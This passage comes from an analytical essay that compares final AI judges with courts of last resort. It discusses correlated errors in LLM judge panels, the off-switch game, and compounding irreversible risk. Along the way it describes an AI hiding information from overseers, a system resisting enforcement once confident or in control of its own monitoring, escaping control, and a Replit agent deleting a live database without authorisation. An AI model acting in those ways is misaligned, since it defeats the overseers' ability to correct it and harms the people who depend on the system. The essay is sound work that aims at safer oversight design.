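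Yin (2026), in *Grading the Graders*, another preprint, argues that some chains of checking do have a proper end. One such end is a proof checker, a small program that tests whether each step of a mathematical proof follows from the rules. Nobody needs a cleverer judge after it to decide whether the proof is valid. A chain can also end at a definition or an agreed standard, such as what counts as a metre. Yin thinks it should never end at another AI model of the same kind, because that model may make its mistakes for the same reasons.

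But Yin also points out that when a language model writes the statement to be proved, the checker can't verify that it's the right statement. If an engineer wants to know that a program never leaks a password, and the model proves only that the program never prints one, the proof can be valid even though the program sends the password over the network. Somebody still has to compare the statement with what the engineer wanted.

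*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) states a theorem that no finite tower of AI supervisors can give an algorithmically certified guarantee that the system at the bottom will keep behaving correctly. Li and colleagues prove a related limit, that no procedure can always determine whether an AI system will keep its goal. For any computer program, they construct an AI system that runs the program in the background and changes its goal if the program ever finishes. A procedure that could always determine whether such a system will keep its goal could also determine whether any given program will finish, which Alan Turing proved impossible.

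The construction rules out any single method that gives a correct answer for every possible system over an unlimited future. A company usually needs an answer about one system over a limited period, and Li and colleagues note that their theorem does not rule out such checks or guarantees that hold with high probability. So the theorem is a weak objection to a final judge in practice. A more useful question is whether AI oversight has the features that make final courts tolerable.

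### Who would appeal a mistaken approval?

Courts rely on losing litigants to point out mistakes, since litigants often know whether they deserved to win. A developer has the same reason to complain if an overseer wrongly rejects its safe system. But if the overseer wrongly approves a dangerous system, the developer is happy with the result and may not know it is wrong. The system may be the only party with the information that would reveal the mistake, and if it is hiding that information, it won't appeal.

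When only one side can appeal, the worse kind of error can become more common. Suppose developers submit 100 systems, of which 10 are dangerous, and a judge is wrong about 10 percent of each kind. It approves 1 dangerous system and rejects the other 9, along with 9 safe ones. The developers of all 18 appeal to a second judge, which is equally accurate and errs independently.

| | After the first judge | After appeals |
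|---|---|---|
| Safe systems blocked | 9 | 0.9 |
| Dangerous systems approved | 1 | 1.9 |
| Total errors | 10 | 2.8 |

The second judge removes most errors but nearly doubles the number of dangerous systems that get through. Criminal appeals in the United States are also one-sided, but they protect against wrongful convictions, which courts consider the worse error.

Debate gives a second AI system a reason to object to a mistaken approval, as long as the two systems don't cooperate. But a human judge may still underrate a true objection. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that the framing of truthful evidence can change how the judge interprets it. A debater could mention a real fault in the same calm tone as twenty trivial ones, and the judge might give it no more weight than the rest.

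### Do AI judges make the same mistakes?

A final court's decision is easier to trust if its members could have made different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested whether the members of a panel of nine AI models from seven families make different mistakes. The models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted an answer as correct if it matched the one that 100 people chose most often.

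Kohli measured how strongly the models' errors were correlated. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, a standard formula gives the number of independent judges they are worth:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent judges. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 1 / 0.39, or about 2.6, independent judges.

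The majority answer from the nine models was right on 72 percent of 1,000 questions. Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same individual weaknesses would have reached about 94 percent. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, though fewer than one such question would be expected if their errors were independent. All nine gave the same answer on 319 questions, and 29 of those answers were wrong. A procedure that sent only disagreements to a final judge would have missed all 29.

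Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since the answer key was a popular vote and Kohli deliberately included questions that people disagreed on. But shared difficulty explained less than a tenth of the shortfall on this test, and the panel was also equivalent to only about two judges when it compared AI answers.

Better models still share errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers with known preferences. Each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they failed together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By the same formula, the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Leading models from different companies shared about as many errors as leading models from one company.

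A panel can still be useful. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a panel of 21 combinations of model and prompt was worth only about 2.6 independent votes, yet it did better than any of its members. But in Kohli's tests, the best single judge did about as well as the panel or better. Even when a panel helps, a company shouldn't treat unanimous approval by nine models as nine separate reasons to release a system.

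Correlated errors do less harm if each one is small. A company can use a panel of AI models to sort customer complaints, look at the ones the panel got wrong, and retrain the models next month. But the same panel is a poor final judge for a decision where one shared mistake would be a disaster.

### Will the system obey?

A court doesn't need a prisoner to agree with his sentence, because other people lock the door. Similarly, people who control the computers an AI system runs on can switch it off without its agreement. But if the system also manages the computers, writes the monitoring software and holds the passwords, enforcing a verdict against it depends on its cooperation, as it does when a court rules against a government that commands the marshals.

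The off-switch game, a simple model that Li and colleagues mention, offers one reason for a system to obey. A robot can act at once or let a person decide whether to stop it. Suppose the action would either benefit the person by 10 or harm them by 10, and the robot thinks a benefit is 60 percent likely. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10, or 2 on average. If the person always judges correctly, they will stop only the harmful actions, so letting them decide is worth 0.6 × 10, or 6 on average.

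If the person is wrong 30 percent of the time, deferring is worth 3, still better than acting. At 40 percent it is worth 2, the same as acting, so the robot gains nothing by deferring. The result also depends on how sure the robot is. If it thinks a benefit is 95 percent likely, acting is worth 9, while deferring to a person who is wrong only 10 percent of the time is worth 8.5.

A robot designed only to achieve the best outcome will defer when it is unsure and stop deferring when it is confident. Its designers need it to defer in both cases, because it may be confident and wrong. Courts likewise expect a governor to obey a ruling even when he is sure that the justices misread the Constitution. This is why Anthropic asks Claude, in its constitution, not to resist correction even when it disagrees, but publishing that request doesn't show that a model will comply under pressure.

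For Hart, a final court's authority depends on how officials behave. The authority of a final judge over AI systems would similarly depend on how those systems behave, at least once people could no longer switch them off. A company can declare who makes the final decision, but it needs evidence from testing that its systems will comply. Li and colleagues list a version of this as an open question, asking whether an authorised change of goal still takes effect once a system is running.

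### When a mistake is permanent

If the first three conditions fail, the ability to repair mistakes can make up for much of the failure. Courts depend on this ability. Fred Korematsu waited 39 years for a court to clear him, which is a disgrace, but a court could still do it. When the Supreme Court misread the law in Lilly Ledbetter's case, Congress could change the rule for later workers.

Now suppose a failure can't be repaired, for instance because an AI system has escaped human control for good. If each new generation of systems brings another round of oversight with a 1 percent chance of such a failure, the chance of getting through n rounds is 0.99ⁿ, which falls to one half when

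n = ln 0.5 / ln 0.99 ≈ 69

| Risk in each round | Rounds until the chance of no failure falls to half | Chance of no failure after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 0.6% |
| 1% | 69 | 37% |
| 0.1% | 693 | 90% |
| 0.01% | 6,932 | 99% |

A court with a 1 percent error rate would also make at least one mistake in about half of all runs of 69 cases. But on average it would decide fewer than one of the 69 wrongly, and its other judgments would still be good. A permanent failure of oversight, by contrast, would prevent all the remaining rounds.

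The calculation assumes that the risk is known and constant. Suppose instead that the method of oversight is equally likely to work perfectly or to carry a 2 percent risk of permanent failure in each round. The average risk in the first round is still 1 percent, but the chance of getting through 69 rounds is about 62 percent, because the method may carry no risk at all. Any constant risk, however small, makes a permanent failure almost certain over enough rounds. But if people learn, so that the risk starts at 1 percent and falls by a tenth after every round, the chance of avoiding one stays above 90 percent.

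Li and colleagues use the same mathematics to decide how often to check an AI system during a long task. In their example of a 100-step task, each step has a 95 percent chance of being right, so the chance that all 100 are right is 0.6 percent. If a checker looks at the work every 13 steps and fixes 99 percent of the faults it finds, the chance that it leaves any fault uncorrected is at most 3.8 percent. Checking helps only because faults are repaired, so it doesn't help if a fault has done permanent damage before the check. Li and colleagues would therefore also put a check before any serious irreversible action.

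Some court decisions are irreversible too. After North Carolina executed Clyde Brown, no court could help him. An execution is the final judgment most like a failure of AI control, but it leaves the legal system able to change its rules for the next defendant. A permanent loss of control over AI could remove the people and institutions that would have made such a change.

### How a final judge could be made safer

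One reply is to make an AI judge's decisions final only for steps that people can reverse. A company could let the judge approve a model for a thousand users if the model runs on the company's own computers, where staff can withdraw it the same afternoon. The company would not let the judge approve publishing the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because nobody can recall downloaded copies.

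To do this, the company has to know in advance which steps are reversible, and it can be wrong about this. It also has to notice problems while it can still reverse them. And it has to technically prevent the system from taking forbidden actions, as well as forbidding them. Li and colleagues recall that a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database without authorisation during a period when nobody was supposed to change the code. If the agent hadn't had the technical access to delete the database, its mistake would have been much easier to repair.

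A series of reversible steps can also add up to an irreversible change. A firm can easily cancel an AI system it has used for a week. After ten years, when the system runs payroll and purchasing and nobody remembers how to do either job, cancelling it may be practically impossible, even though each extension of its role looked minor. Somebody would have to review the system's whole role from time to time and keep enough trained people to take over.

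Another reply is to place the power to correct errors outside the hierarchy of judges, as legal systems do with legislatures and clemency. In a small example from Li and colleagues, the Australian government published a report by the consultancy Deloitte that contained a fabricated quotation from a court judgment. The error became public after a university researcher alerted the media. The quotation would have seemed plausible to anyone inside the process who read only the report and didn't look up the judgment to check it.

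An outside corrector needs information that the chain of AI judges didn't produce. Otherwise it will be no better placed than the appeal judges in the early Post Office cases. It also needs enough time and the power to stop the system. Li and colleagues warn that a person who signs off without these may simply take the blame for the machine.

The outside corrector doesn't need the last word on whether a system is safe. It could have only the power to pause the system, which would make a mistaken intervention easy to undo. The pause would need a limit, or whoever held the power could block a system indefinitely, as the United States used its veto to block appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body. A pause might lapse after a month unless the corrector produced evidence that the principal found good enough. In an emergency, a month may be too short to gather any evidence, so the principal would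 still have to decide under uncertainty.

A third reply is to use judges whose errors differ. Hossain and colleagues found some benefit in this. Six leading models were worth 1.9 independent judges, and adding five smaller models with openly available weights raised that to 3.8. On a set of questions about the safety of answers, the mixed panel's majority vote was right 71 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the six leading models and 68 percent for a panel of only GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. On the other set, the three-model panel was right 93 percent of the time and the mixed panel 92 percent. Adding a weak judge can make a panel more independent but less accurate, because the weak judge is wrong more often.

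Checks that don't use language models should differ more. Yin recommends running the program, measuring the physical result or using a proof checker, since a persuasive explanation can't change the results. These checks work well for a program or a bridge, but much less well for predicting things like whether a system would try to avoid being shut down next year.

To choose a good panel, a company also has to know where its judges make the same mistakes. Hossain and colleagues suggest testing the judges on a small set of questions whose answers people trust. Such a set can contain only questions that people can already answer. Two judges that make different mistakes on those may still make the same mistake on the harder questions that are the reason for having AI judges.
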